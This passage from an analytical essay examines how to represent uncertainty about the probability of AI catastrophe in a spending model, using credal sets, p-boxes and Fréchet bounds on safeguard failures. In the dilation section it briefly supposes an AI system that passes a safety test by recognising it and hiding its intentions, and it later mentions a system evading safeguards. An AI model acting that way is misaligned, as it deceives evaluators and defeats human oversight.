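The last column shows one way the shape of the distribution matters. A government that can learn δ₀ before it acts can avoid spending money on mitigation if the risk is negligible. With the distribution in the bottom row, it has a 90% chance of discovering that there is no risk and saving the whole cost of mitigation. It should be willing to pay up to 58 days of consumption per person for that research, whereas a government that already knew the risk was 1% should pay nothing.

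The shape also matters if the decision depends on a threshold. A regulator who requires at least 95% confidence that the risk is below 5% would accept the first three distributions and reject the fourth.

The proof fails if the probability enters the model non-linearly, as an annual risk does when it accumulates over many years. If the annual risk is known to be 1%, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years is 39%. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, its mean is still 1%, but the chance over 50 years is 32%. In the second case, a run of safe years would also be evidence that the annual risk is 0.

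The mean of δ₀ also isn't enough if δ₀ is correlated with another uncertain input. Suppose δ₀ is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.1%, and spending can remove half the risk either way. The mean is 0.6%, so the government should spend 15%. But AI might be most dangerous in the worlds where it is hardest to make safe. If spending could remove 90% of the smaller risk and only 10% of the larger one, the average removable share would still be half, but the best policy would be to spend nothing. An analyst who samples the two inputs independently would miss this.

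### Jones's simulations

Jones uses Monte Carlo simulation to allow for uncertainty about five inputs, drawing each independently from a uniform distribution. In the main version, δ₀ ranges from 0 to 2%, the share of the risk that spending can remove from 0 to 1, and the share of this removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 0.99. The value of life ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 times its baseline, and the period lasts between 5 and 20 years. Jones computes the best level of spending for each of 10 million sets of draws.

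| Version | Mean of the optimal shares of GDP | Runs where the optimum is zero | Runs where it is at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ from 0 to 2% | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| δ₀ from 0 to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |
| δ₀ from 0 to 2%, valuing one future generation | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |

The 8.1% is the average of the best spending levels across runs, each calculated as if the government already knew all five inputs. A real government has to choose one level without knowing them, and the best single choice is generally not the average of the best choices in each run. So 8.1% is not necessarily what a government should spend, even if it accepts Jones's distributions.

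The difference is easiest to see when only δ₀ varies. If δ₀ is uniform from 0 to 2% and Jones's other inputs stay at their baseline values, the best spending levels for the individual runs average about 13.7% of GDP. The best single level is 15.8%, the same as if δ₀ were certain to be 1%, because expected loss depends only on the mean of δ₀. The single level is higher because the average counts every run equally, while expected loss gives more weight to the dangerous runs, where spending too little does more harm than spending too much does in the safe ones.

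With all five of Jones's distributions, minimising the expected loss gives a single best share of about 10.6%, compared with the 8.1% average. If δ₀ can be as high as 10%, it is about 27%, compared with 20.7%. The 33.1% of runs with an optimum of zero also doesn't mean that a government should give one-third weight to spending nothing. It is the probability that the government would wish it had spent nothing if it later learned the true values. (All these percentages inherit the problem with units in Jones's calibration.)

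Climate economists already know about this mistake. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, compared averaged Monte Carlo runs with a version of the climate-economy model DICE in which the decision maker allows for all possible futures in every period. Averaging the optimal policies could give the wrong sign for the effect of uncertainty. It could also give contradictory advice, with a stricter policy measured by emissions cuts but a looser one measured by spending. Lemoine and Rudik (2017) formally set out the shortcomings of the Monte Carlo approach, then developed a recursive alternative.

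The economist Danial Lashkari, who discussed Jones's paper at a conference, asks in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* whether the decision maker should be averse to ambiguity, choosing the policy with the best worst case over a set of probabilities. Lashkari doesn't raise the averaging problem, but does point out that society will learn about the danger while it is adopting AI, whereas the decision maker in Jones's paper chooses only once. This matters for the choice of encoding too, because the shape of a distribution affects the decision when learning is possible.

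### The case against using these numbers

All of this assumes that the experts' estimates are worth entering in a model. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that governments have to justify costly policies to people who disagree, and that nobody can justify these numbers. They don't object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events, or to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise.

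"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" describes three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic to accept a probability estimate. The forecaster could count similar past events, but human extinction caused by AI has no good reference class. The forecaster could also derive the probability from a theory, as astronomers do when they extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the frequency of large ones, but no comparable theory exists for technological progress or governance. The remaining option is the forecaster's own judgement, which the sceptic could trust if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions.

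Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Their scores differ only on events with a probability below 1%, and then only slightly. An evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster would score better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score (the average squared error). Underestimates are much easier to penalize. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to err on the high side.

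In the running case, for example, if the true δ₀ were 0.01%, the best policy would be to spend nothing. A forecaster who never went below 1% would lead the government to spend 15%, and no feasible amount of scoring would reveal the error.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters. If they had to rely on any of the estimates from the 2022 tournament, they would choose the superforecasters' figures over the AI experts', although the two groups have since proved about equally accurate on the short-range questions. They are wary of expected-value calculations in general, because a large enough harm makes even a tiny probability decisive. They think governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

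### The case for a precise number

A government that rejects the estimates still has to set a budget, and that budget can be compared with the optimal one in the model. In the running case, spending nothing is the best choice only if δ₀ is below 0.29%. Officials who spend nothing because they consider the probability unknowable are acting as if it were below that level, and writing down a number would at least let other people challenge it.

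Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that help when the risk is negligible also favours one end of the range. A reader commenting below the essay points out that, because the risk is uncertain, governments should also ask whether their policies would be good enough if it were high. The reader also questions how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They partly answer these objections in advance by placing the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

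A more philosophical defence of precise probabilities comes from betting. Suppose someone's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A person who values a ticket on catastrophe at 10 cents and a ticket on no catastrophe at 95 cents would pay $1.05 for the pair, which always pays exactly $1. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the person accepts and is certain to lose on. People can avoid Dutch books by making their prices obey the laws of probability. (Nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction, so the tickets are only a way to test whether someone's preferences are consistent.)

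The basic argument supports consistency more than precision. Someone who thinks the probability is between 1% and 10% could avoid a guaranteed loss to any bookmaker by buying the catastrophe ticket only at 1 cent or less, selling it only at 10 cents or more, and refusing to trade at prices in between.

But such a person can miss a guaranteed profit. Suppose a bookmaker offers the catastrophe ticket for 4 cents and later the no-catastrophe ticket for 94 cents. Buying both costs 98 cents and is certain to return $1. The person with the range of 1% to 10% can refuse both, because neither ticket is a good buy at every probability in the range. Anyone with a single probability would buy at least one, since the catastrophe ticket is a good buy if that probability is above 4% and the other is a good buy if it is below 6%. Defenders of ranges can answer that a sensible person who knew both offers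 were coming would consider them together. The argument is therefore strongest when people must make decisions one at a time without knowing what the next will be, as governments often do.

Precise numbers also keep information that rounding loses. If an analyst rounded the superforecasters' 0.38% to the nearest whole percent to avoid false precision, the estimate would become zero, and the best policy would change from spending 5% to spending nothing. In geopolitical forecasting tournaments, rounding answers into seven broad categories made even mediocre forecasters less accurate.

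Gregory Lewis, who studies catastrophic risks, proposes keeping the precise estimate and adding a statement of its resilience, which is how far the forecaster expects it to move with more evidence or thought. A forecaster might say "0.38%, but with another month's work I would expect to change it by a factor of two". The estimate can go straight into an expected-loss calculation, and the statement of resilience helps the reader decide whether to pay for that month's work before acting. The statement also distinguishes the two players in Lohn's die example who both answer 1/3, since only one expects that answer to change.

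An estimate of the likelihood of AI catastrophe may be resilient only because there is not yet much evidence that could change it. In the 2023 debate, the answer to even one of the best questions the participants found would hardly have narrowed the gap between them. A sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned participant at 25% could therefore both truthfully report that they didn't expect their estimates to change much by 2030. In the die example, the same resilience would mean that the player had seen all the faces.

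## Using a set of probabilities

A set of probabilities can record the difference between the two players in Lohn's die example who both answer 1/3. The player who has seen three faces holds every probability from 1/6 to 4/6, while the player who has inspected all six holds only 1/3. A statement of resilience also records the difference, but it gives neither player a reason to bet differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee whose members each hold one exact opinion that the evidence leaves open. An event's lower probability is the smallest that any member gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. As Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, set out, each determines the other:

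upper(A) = 1 − lower(not A)

If the range for AI catastrophe is 0.1% to 2%, the range for no catastrophe is 98% to 99.9%.

Defenders of credal sets think weak evidence calls for them. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) quotes the philosopher Isaac Levi's view that a definite number can be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Elga's own objection to credal sets concerns sequences of bets.

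The statistician Peter Walley interpreted the two bounds as prices. The lower probability is the most someone would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the least they would accept to sell one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* gives the theorem that a person's buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lower bounds of some set of probabilities.

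But different sets can produce the same prices. A set containing only 0.1% and 2% has the same bounds as one that also contains every value in between. In the running case, spending 5% of GDP is the best policy only when δ₀ is between 0.29% and 0.57%, so it is best for some members of the full set but for neither member of the smaller one.

### What separate intervals leave out

For a single yes-or-no event, one number fixes the distribution, so a credal set without gaps is an interval. With several linked variables, an analyst who keeps only the interval for each variable loses information.

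Suppose one expert gives AI takeover a 2% chance and thinks half of takeovers would be catastrophic. Another gives takeover a 10% chance but thinks only a tenth would be catastrophic. Both put the probability of a catastrophic takeover at 1%, and if that is δ₀, both favour spending 15%. An analyst who records only the ranges, 2% to 10% and 10% to 50%, and multiplies their endpoints gets 0.2% to 5%, which rules out none of the three policies. A credal set gives exactly 1% because it keeps each expert's two estimates paired.

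Sets can also preserve agreement that averaging loses. Two forecasters might agree that a pair of safeguards would fail independently, but one gives each safeguard a 1/3 chance of failing and the other gives each 2/3. Averaging their distributions gives each safeguard a 1/2 chance of failing, but gives joint failure a 5/18 chance (about 28%) instead of the 25% that independence requires. A set containing only their two distributions keeps the independence. Many definitions, including the one in *Imprecise Probability I*, don't allow such a set because they require convexity, meaning that the set must contain every weighted average of its members. Levi also argued for convexity. For a model with several safeguards, this requirement may be too restrictive.

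### Credal networks

A credal network is a Bayesian network with a credal set in place of each exact probability. In an invented example, the chance that transformative AI arrives within ten years (a) is between 10% and 50%. The risk of extinction is between 1% and 3% if it arrives (b) and between 0 and 1% if it doesn't (c). Then

δ₀ = a · b + (1 − a) · c

The smallest result is 0.1%, when a is 10% and the conditional probabilities are 1% given arrival and 0 given non-arrival. The largest is 2%, when a is 50% and the conditional probabilities are 3% and 1%. An analyst who treated a and 1 − a as unrelated intervals would add 50% of 3% to 90% of 1% and get an upper bound of 2.4%. That bound is too high because the probabilities of arrival and non-arrival must sum to 100%, so they can't be 50% and 90%.

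δ₀ is linear in each input when the others are fixed, so its minimum and maximum lie at the ends of the input ranges. With three inputs, there are only eight combinations of endpoints to check, but 20 inputs would give more than a million. The calculation also assumes that any value of one input can occur with any value of the others. If the experts who expect transformative AI soon are also the ones who think it fairly safe, the resulting range is too wide.

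### Eliciting the interval

After the analyst specifies the event, the horizon and the policies, the expert gives the highest price they would pay for the ticket and the lowest price they would accept to sell it. The analyst can check these prices by asking about the opposite ticket. An expert who would sell the catastrophe ticket for 2 cents should be willing to pay 98 cents for the no-catastrophe ticket.

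The analyst also needs to know what the expert means by a range. An expert who is 90% sure that the right figure lies between 0.1% and 2% is describing a second-order distribution, and only its mean would matter in the running case. The ends of a credal set, unlike those of a confidence interval, mark the lowest and highest values the expert would defend, and the expert puts no weights on the values between them.

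Asking for a forecast in more than one form helps. *Imprecise Probability I* quotes a forecaster who noticed that people's forecasts imply earlier dates for AI events when they are asked how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% or 90% chance than when they are asked for the chance within 10, 20 or 50 years. People may be answering the first question from the most alarming distribution in their set and the second from the most reassuring. If so, the two answers are the ends of a range, and averaging them would discard that range.

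The expert should also give a best guess. Lyon (2017) combines intervals with single values and reports evidence that this makes pooled estimates more accurate. Rewarding experts for accuracy is harder with ranges. Single probabilities can be scored with strictly proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect their best score only if they report what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that no rule giving a single numerical score can do the same for sets.

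The analyst then has to decide whose range to use:

- **The range across experts.** Treating the three estimates from the expert studies as values of δ₀ gives 0.1% to 25%. This keeps anything on which all the experts agree, but each new expert can only widen it, and one eccentric can set a bound. Nor does a wide range necessarily mean that evidence is scarce, because two well-informed experts may simply conflict.
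- **One expert's range.** This is usually narrower and easier to interpret, but the analyst has to justify the choice of expert.
- **A neighbourhood around a reference distribution.** The analyst starts with a distribution P₀ and includes every mixture (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ, where Q can be any distribution at all. Chau and colleagues list these ε-contamination models among the common types of imprecise probability.

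For a rare event, a neighbourhood extends almost entirely upwards. If P₀ gives catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and ε is 1.9%, the range is about 0.1% to 2%. Even an ε of 0.5% raises the upper bound to 0.6%, which is above the point where spending 15% becomes best. So a sceptic who allows a 1 in 200 chance that their whole model of AI is worthless can't rule out the most expensive policy.

### A range of 0.1% to 2% in Jones's model

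In Jones's model, the best share of GDP to spend is 0% when δ₀ is 0.1% and 23.2% when it is 2%. The best share stays at zero until δ₀ reaches about 0.24% and then rises continuously, so every share from 0% to 23.2% is best for some δ₀ in the set. A uniform distribution over the same range has a mean of 1.05% and gives a single best share of about 16.4%.

In the running case, each policy now has a range of expected losses: 0.12 to 2.44 years of consumption for spending nothing, and 0.26 to 1.83 for spending 15%. The two policies should be compared under the same member of the set. For any single member, spending 15% is at most 0.14 years (about 50 days) worse than spending nothing, and it can be 0.61 years (about seven months) better. Subtracting one range from the other gives a misleading spread, from 1.7 years worse to 2.2 years better, because it pairs a δ₀ of 2% under one policy with 0.1%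 under the other. Which policy is best still depends on the member, and there are several rival rules for choosing when it does.

### Updating on evidence

When new evidence arrives, the analyst applies Bayes' rule to every member of the set and drops any member that had given the evidence zero probability. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, R, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. A member with probability p moves to

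p′ = Rp / (Rp + 1 − p)

| Likelihood ratio | Range for δ₀ | Policies that are best for some member |
|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | 0.1% to 2% | 0%, 5%, 15% |
| 5 | 0.5% to 9.3% | 5%, 15% |
| 10 | 1.0% to 16.9% | 15% |
| 1/10 | 0.01% to 0.2% | 0% |

With a ratio of 5, the interval becomes more than four times as wide, but spending nothing is no longer best for any member. With a ratio of 10, the interval is wider still and only one policy remains. The width in percentage points is thus a poor guide to how useful the evidence was. The odds at the upper bound are about 20 times those at the lower bound in every row, so the evidence moved the interval without reducing the members' disagreement about the odds.

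The table also applies only if everyone agrees on the likelihood ratio. If some members think it is 2 and others think it is 10, the range becomes 0.2% to 16.9%, and all three policies are open again. This is probably the more realistic case, because people who disagree about AI risk often disagree about what a given piece of evidence would show.

### Why the interval from 0 to 1 never learns

Bayes' rule can't narrow the interval from 0 to 1, which looks like the honest choice for someone who knows nothing. Updating leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged. It shifts the probabilities in between, but every value in the interval still has some starting point that leads to it, so the updated set again runs from 0 to 1. For example, a likelihood ratio of 10 raises 50% to 91%, but it also raises 9.1% to 50%. Philosophers call this failure to narrow belief inertia.

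Walley accepted this result because he considered complete ignorance a trivial state and thought nobody should expect much from a model of it. He added that sets close to complete ignorance can still give reasonable answers. For example, the set for an event of unknown frequency could contain every Beta distribution whose two parameters add up to 2. The probability that the event happens on the first trial can then be anything between 0 and 1. After 100 trials without the event, the upper probability that it happens on the next trial is only about 2%. The bounds move because no distribution in the set was certain of the frequency beforehand. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of sets.

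*Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) reviews a method that draws reliable conclusions from data without using prior distributions. The method needs data and a statistical model that links them to the unknown quantity, just as the Beta example needs repeated trials, but neither the data nor the model is available for AI catastrophe.

Another proposal is to drop members that predicted the evidence badly. Suppose the evidence had a 50% chance of appearing if a catastrophe was coming and a 10% chance otherwise. If the analyst drops every member that gave the evidence less than half the probability that the best member did, and updates the rest, the interval from 0% to 100% becomes 75% to 100%. That is a large change from one observation, and its size depends on the cut-off. For the range of 0.1% to 2%, the same rule would drop no members, because they all gave the evidence a probability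 between 10% and 11%.

In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder raises the problem for people who include every distribution compatible with the evidence. According to *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, they can't learn if they keep the extreme distributions, but they seem to go beyond the evidence if they remove them. An analyst of AI catastrophe has to go beyond the evidence. A lower bound of 0.1% is partly a judgement that smaller values aren't worth taking seriously, and the analyst should say so.

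### When any result widens the range

Evidence can also widen the bounds no matter which result is observed, which is called dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, work through an example of Walley's in which someone tosses a coin twice. Each toss has exactly a 1/2 chance of heads, but the second may depend on the first in some unknown way, anywhere from always matching it to always being the opposite.

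If the second toss lands heads, the first was certainly heads under one hypothesis and certainly tails under the other. The probability that the first toss was heads therefore goes from exactly 1/2 to anything between 0 and 1. The same happens if the second toss lands tails.

The philosopher Roger White uses dilation to object to credal sets. Someone takes a claim you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. They then paint over the markings that show which side is heads. The coin lands with the claim facing up. White thinks this tells you nothing about whether it landed heads, so your probability for heads should still be 1/2, but a credal set gives 0 to 1. It would give the same range if the denial had landed facing up. White also appeals to the Reflection Principle, which requires your present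 beliefs to match what you expect to believe later. If you know that you will end up with 0 to 1 either way, you should apparently hold that range already, even though you know that the coin is fair.

James Joyce, another philosopher, replies that the result is irrelevant only to someone who gives the claim a probability of exactly 1/2. A member of the set who is 90% sure of the claim should be 90% sure of heads on seeing it, and 10% sure on seeing its denial. These average to 50%, so each member satisfies the Reflection Principle. The two results give the same interval but different sets, because a member near the top of the interval after one result is near the bottom after the other. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account can lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with that principle. Joyce's reply seems to work for someone who keeps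 track of the whole set, but an analyst who records only the interval can't use it.

Something similar could happen with a safety test. Suppose everyone agrees that δ₀ is 1% and that an AI system has an even chance of passing, but nobody knows whether a pass would mean that the system is safe or that it recognised the test and hid its intentions. If catastrophe can follow only a pass, a pass raises the probability to 2% and a fail lowers it to zero. If catastrophe can follow only a fail, a pass lowers it to zero and a fail raises it to 2%. Either result therefore gives a range of 0 to 2%. Spending 15% was clearly best before the test, but afterwards each of the three policies is best for some probability in that range.

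This undermines the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that, roughly, free information is worth having. But Pedersen and Wheeler point out that dilation can occur only if the evidence leaves open some dependence between the two events. For the safety test, it would be enough for the experts to agree beforehand that a pass can't raise the probability of catastrophe. A pass would then give 0 to 1% and a fail 1% to 2%, and after a fail only the 15% policy would remain.

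### Are the endpoints just as arbitrary?

If nobody can justify a probability of 1% over 1.1%, it is hard to see how anyone could justify a lower bound of 0.1% over 0.11%. Using a set of sets would just raise the same problem again. The philosopher Jon Williamson concludes that a single probability is the right place to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead recommends, on pragmatic grounds, the simplest model that can do the job. For example, someone predicting the tides has to include the moon but can leave out Venus. On this view, a set is worth using because a single probability can't represent suspended judgement, while a set of sets adds complexity for little gain.

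Putting a distribution over the interval also requires an arbitrary choice. One analyst might use a uniform distribution from 0.1% to 2%, which has a mean of 1.05%, so the best policy is to spend 15%. Another might describe the same range as "one in N", with N between 50 and 1,000. A uniform distribution over N gives a mean risk of about 0.32%, and the best policy is to spend 5%. Yet both analysts claim to know only that the risk lies within the same range. The philosopher Jacob Chandler has used this kind of example to defend sets, since the set of all distributions over the range is the same in either description.

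Defenders of imprecise credences have recently made a similar case about the long-term future. They argue that estimates of an action's effects over centuries may depend on conflicting intuitions, which any single prior, or any distribution over priors, would have to weight arbitrarily. Critics answer that an analyst can widen the distribution to reflect ignorance, but this wouldn't help in the running case, where only the mean affects the decision. Their better argument, which also applies to government budgets, is that refusing to assign a value can amount to assigning zero. The two sides also disagree about possibilities nobody has thought of. Critics would assume that these cancel out unless someone can give a reason to expect otherwise, while defenders think general arguments can cast doubt on that assumption even when nobody can list the possibilities.

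Each of the three spending policies is best for some probability in the set as long as the lower bound is below 0.29% and the upper bound is above 0.57%. Raising the lower bound from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore keeps all three policies on the list, but raising it to 0.3% removes the option of spending nothing. An analyst can report how far each endpoint would have to move to change the list, and should defend an endpoint most carefully when a small move would change it.

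The analyst should also be wary of widening a range without new evidence. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, argue that it can be rational to move arbitrarily from a set of probabilities to one of its members, but not from a single probability to a set. They imagine Delia, who gives intelligent alien life a 10% chance, widens this to the interval from 0 to 1, and then settles on 90% because it is more fun to believe. Someone could do the same with AI catastrophe by starting at 0.1%, widening this to a range of 0.1% to 2%, and then entering 2% in the model. The best policy would change from spending nothing to spending 15% without any new evidence about AI.

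## Using probability boxes when distributions and dependence are unknown

A p-box lets an analyst enter the few things they know about a quantity, such as its range and its average, without choosing a distribution that fits them. A cumulative curve F gives, for each value x, the probability that the quantity is no larger than x, and the unknown true curve lies somewhere between the box's two curves:

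lower(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ upper(x)

An interval is enough to bound the probability of a yes-or-no event, so a p-box for δ₀ treats δ₀ itself as the uncertain quantity. Jones also treats δ₀ as uncertain, giving it a uniform distribution from 0 to 2%.

### Building a box from a range and a mean

If an analyst knows only a minimum a and a maximum b, the upper curve jumps to 1 at a and the lower curve stays at 0 until b. This box carries no more information than the interval from a to b. Iskandar (2021), in *Probability Bound Analysis*, gives the formulas for an analyst who also knows the mean μ:

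upper(x) = (b − μ)/(b − x) for a ≤ x < μ, and 1 from μ upwards

lower(x) = 0 below μ, (x − μ)/(x − a) for μ ≤ x < b, and 1 at b

Suppose an analyst accepts only Jones's range (0 to 2%) and mean (1%) for δ₀, and wants to know how likely it is that δ₀ exceeds 0.29%, the point at which spending 5% of GDP becomes better than spending nothing. The most reassuring distribution puts as much probability as possible at 0.29% and the rest at 2%, to keep the mean at 1%. By the formula, the probability at 0.29% is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0.29), or about 58%, which leaves about 42% at 2%. So the chance that δ₀ exceeds 0.29% is at least 42%, and it could be 100%, because δ₀ might be exactly 1%. Jones's uniform distribution gives 85%, but that figure also depends on the distribution's shape.

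More information narrows the box. Iskandar also gives formulas for a known median or standard deviation. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) notes that even qualitative facts about a distribution's shape can help considerably. The table shows this for δ₀.

| What the analyst knows about δ₀ | Chance that δ₀ exceeds 0.29% | Policies that could minimise expected loss |
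|---|---|---|
| Range of 0 to 2% | 0 to 100% | 0%, 5%, 15% |
| Range, and a median of 1% | 50% to 100% | 5%, 15% |
| Range, and a mean of 1% | 42% to 100% | 15% |
| Range, mean, and a standard deviation of 0.58% | 60% to 100% | 15% |
| Range, mean, and a symmetric shape with one peak | 85% to 100% | 15% |

If the analyst knows the mean of δ₀ and the other inputs are fixed, the box doesn't change which option has the lowest expected loss, because δ₀ affects that choice only through its mean. The box matters for other questions, such as how likely the government is to regret its spending. Most of the expert panels report medians, which are less helpful for the decision because they don't determine the mean. With a median of 1%, the mean is 0.5% if half the probability is at zero and the rest at 1%, but 1.5% if half is at 1% and the rest at 2%.

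The analyst also has to store the mean separately, because the two curves don't preserve it. The upper curve is itself a distribution with a mean of about 0.31%, and the lower curve has a mean of about 1.69%. A program that calculated expected losses from the curves alone would put the 5% policy back on the list.

A p-box is therefore an awkward fit for δ₀. Flood records might establish the average loss but not the shape of its distribution, whereas for AI the sceptics and the concerned group disagree about the average itself. P-boxes are probably more useful for the other inputs to a risk model, and for showing how much a result depends on the chosen shape of a distribution.

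### Multiplying along a chain

Suppose experts give transformative AI a probability of 0.2 to 0.6, a takeover 0.1 to 0.5 if it arrives, and a catastrophe 0.05 to 0.4 if there is a takeover. Interval arithmetic multiplies the lowest values together and then the highest:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1% and 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12%

The highest values are three, five and eight times the lowest, so their product varies by a factor of 120. If it is δ₀, all three spending policies remain options, although multiplying the midpoints gives 2.7%, which would make spending 15% the clear choice.

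Multiplying the probabilities doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Multiplying would be wrong if the experts had given an overall probability for each step. Three events with overall probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40% could all occur together anywhere from 0% to 40% of the time.

### Safeguards and pathways

When an analyst knows the overall probabilities a and b of two events but not how they depend on each other, the Fréchet bounds give the limits:

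P(A and B) is between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

P(A or B) is between max(a, b) and min(1, a + b)

Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) explain in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* that two events can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs, and that they must overlap if their probabilities add up to more than 1. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no tighter bounds are possible without information about dependence.

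If two safeguards fail independently with probabilities of 1% and 2%, the probability that both fail is 0.02%. If their dependence is unknown, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1%. If a catastrophe happens exactly when both fail, this probability is δ₀. Assuming independence then supports spending nothing, while using the upper bound supports spending 15%.

Adding more safeguards may not help. Ten safeguards that each fail 1% of the time would almost never all fail together if their failures were independent. But when the dependence is unknown, the upper bound on the probability that all ten fail is still 1%, because one weakness could defeat them all.

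Analysts often know the direction of the dependence even if they don't know its strength. Ferson and colleagues give the example of components with the same manufacturer and repair history, which are more likely to fail together than independent ones. The same seems likely for AI safeguards that one company builds and tests, or that a single capable system is trying to evade. If the dependence can't be negative, assuming independence gives the lowest possible chance that both safeguards fail. The lower bound therefore rises from zero to 0.02%, while the upper bound stays at 1%.

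A correlation coefficient ρ can fill in the values between the bounds:

P(A and B) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

For these safeguards, a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance of joint failure to 0.16%, eight times the value under independence. A correlation of 0.3 raises it to 0.44%, enough to make spending 5% the best policy, and 0.5 raises it to 0.72%, enough to make spending 15% the best. The correlation can't go above about 0.70, where the formula reaches the Fréchet limit. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, build these limits into the calculation because without them the formula can return negative probabilities.

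Dependence matters much less when either of two rare events would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If misuse has a 0.4% chance of causing one and misalignment has a 0.6% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.998% under independence and between 0.6% and 1% under unknown dependence. The upper bound is barely higher than the figure under independence because two rare, independent events hardly ever coincide. Spending 15% is best throughout the range from 0.6% to 1%.

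This reassurance doesn't hold for a long list of likelier pathways. If each of the 18 risks that the Delphi experts put at 10% or more had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but could be anywhere from 10% to 100% if their dependence were unknown.

### Where dependence mattered in a pressure tank

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues test their method on a standard engineering example, a pump that fills a pressure tank. The tank can rupture if it is faulty, if a relay fails, or if the pressure switch and at least one of three backup parts both fail. Engineers draw these combinations as a fault tree, in which "and" and "or" gates connect the failures of parts to the failure of the whole system.

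| Dependence between failures | Ruptures per million uses | Chance of meeting a limit of 100 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 29.5 to 40.5 | 96.9% to 100% |
| Partly known | 29.5 to 65.5 | 88% to 100% |
| Unknown | 25.0 to 190.5 | 0 to 100% |

The middle column uses an interval for each part's failure probability. The last column replaces the three relays' intervals with p-boxes of the kind analysts build from a limited number of tests. Someone who assumed independence would probably approve the tank, but without any assumption about dependence, the analysis can't support approval or rejection.

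Nearly all the extra risk comes from the one "and" gate. In an earlier version by Ferson and colleagues, which uses single estimates for the parts, the pressure switch and a backup part fail together about once in 60 million uses if they are independent. If their dependence is unknown, they could fail together up to 100 times per million uses, which is the switch's own failure rate. When Ferson and colleagues specified a weak correlation at this gate and left the relay's dependence on the rest unknown, the bounds on the whole system's failure rate were only 34.99 to 35.04 per million. An analyst with little time should therefore study how the switch and its backups might fail together.

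The two studies also show that a correlation means little without the formula used to convert it into a joint probability. Both use a correlation of 0.15 at the "and" gate in their partly known cases. With interval inputs, Ferson and colleagues get an upper bound of 41 ruptures per million, while Miralles-Dolz and colleagues get 65.5. Most of the difference arises because the studies use different formulas. For rare failures, one formula gives a joint probability much higher than the value under independence, while the other barely changes it.

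For quantities that can take many values, such as deaths or costs, a correlation and a formula for events don't fully describe dependence. Analysts use a copula, a function C that describes how quantities vary together, separately from how each varies alone. If two quantities have cumulative distribution functions F and G, the probability that the first is at most x and the second at most y is C(F(x), G(y)). Independence corresponds to C(u, v) = uv, and the strongest positive dependence to min(u, v). Many copulas can share the same correlation, so trying several correlations within one family usually gives narrower bounds than allowing every copula.

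Miralles-Dolz and colleagues point out a second level of dependence, between an analyst's uncertainties about two probabilities. Suppose two safeguards fail independently, but each one's failure probability is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. If the two uncertainties are unrelated, the average chance that both safeguards fail is 9%. It is 13% if the two probabilities must be the same, and 5% if they must differ. This second kind of dependence arose in the 2022 essay that estimated AI risk at 1.6%, when its simulations mixed different respondents' answers.

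### Iskandar's algorithm

Fréchet's formulas apply to events. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) gives a general procedure for models that calculate a cost or a number of deaths from several uncertain inputs. The procedure requires only the ability to run the model at chosen input values.

1. **Slice the boxes.** The analyst cuts each input's probability scale into slices, for example 20 slices of 5%. A slice from c to d covers the input values from the point where the upper curve reaches c to the point where the lower curve reaches d. In the box for δ₀ with a mean of 1%, the bottom slice covers 0 to 1.05% and the top slice covers 0.95% to 2%.
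2. **Find the least and greatest output in each cell.** A cell combines one slice from each input, and a computer searches it for the model's lowest and highest results.
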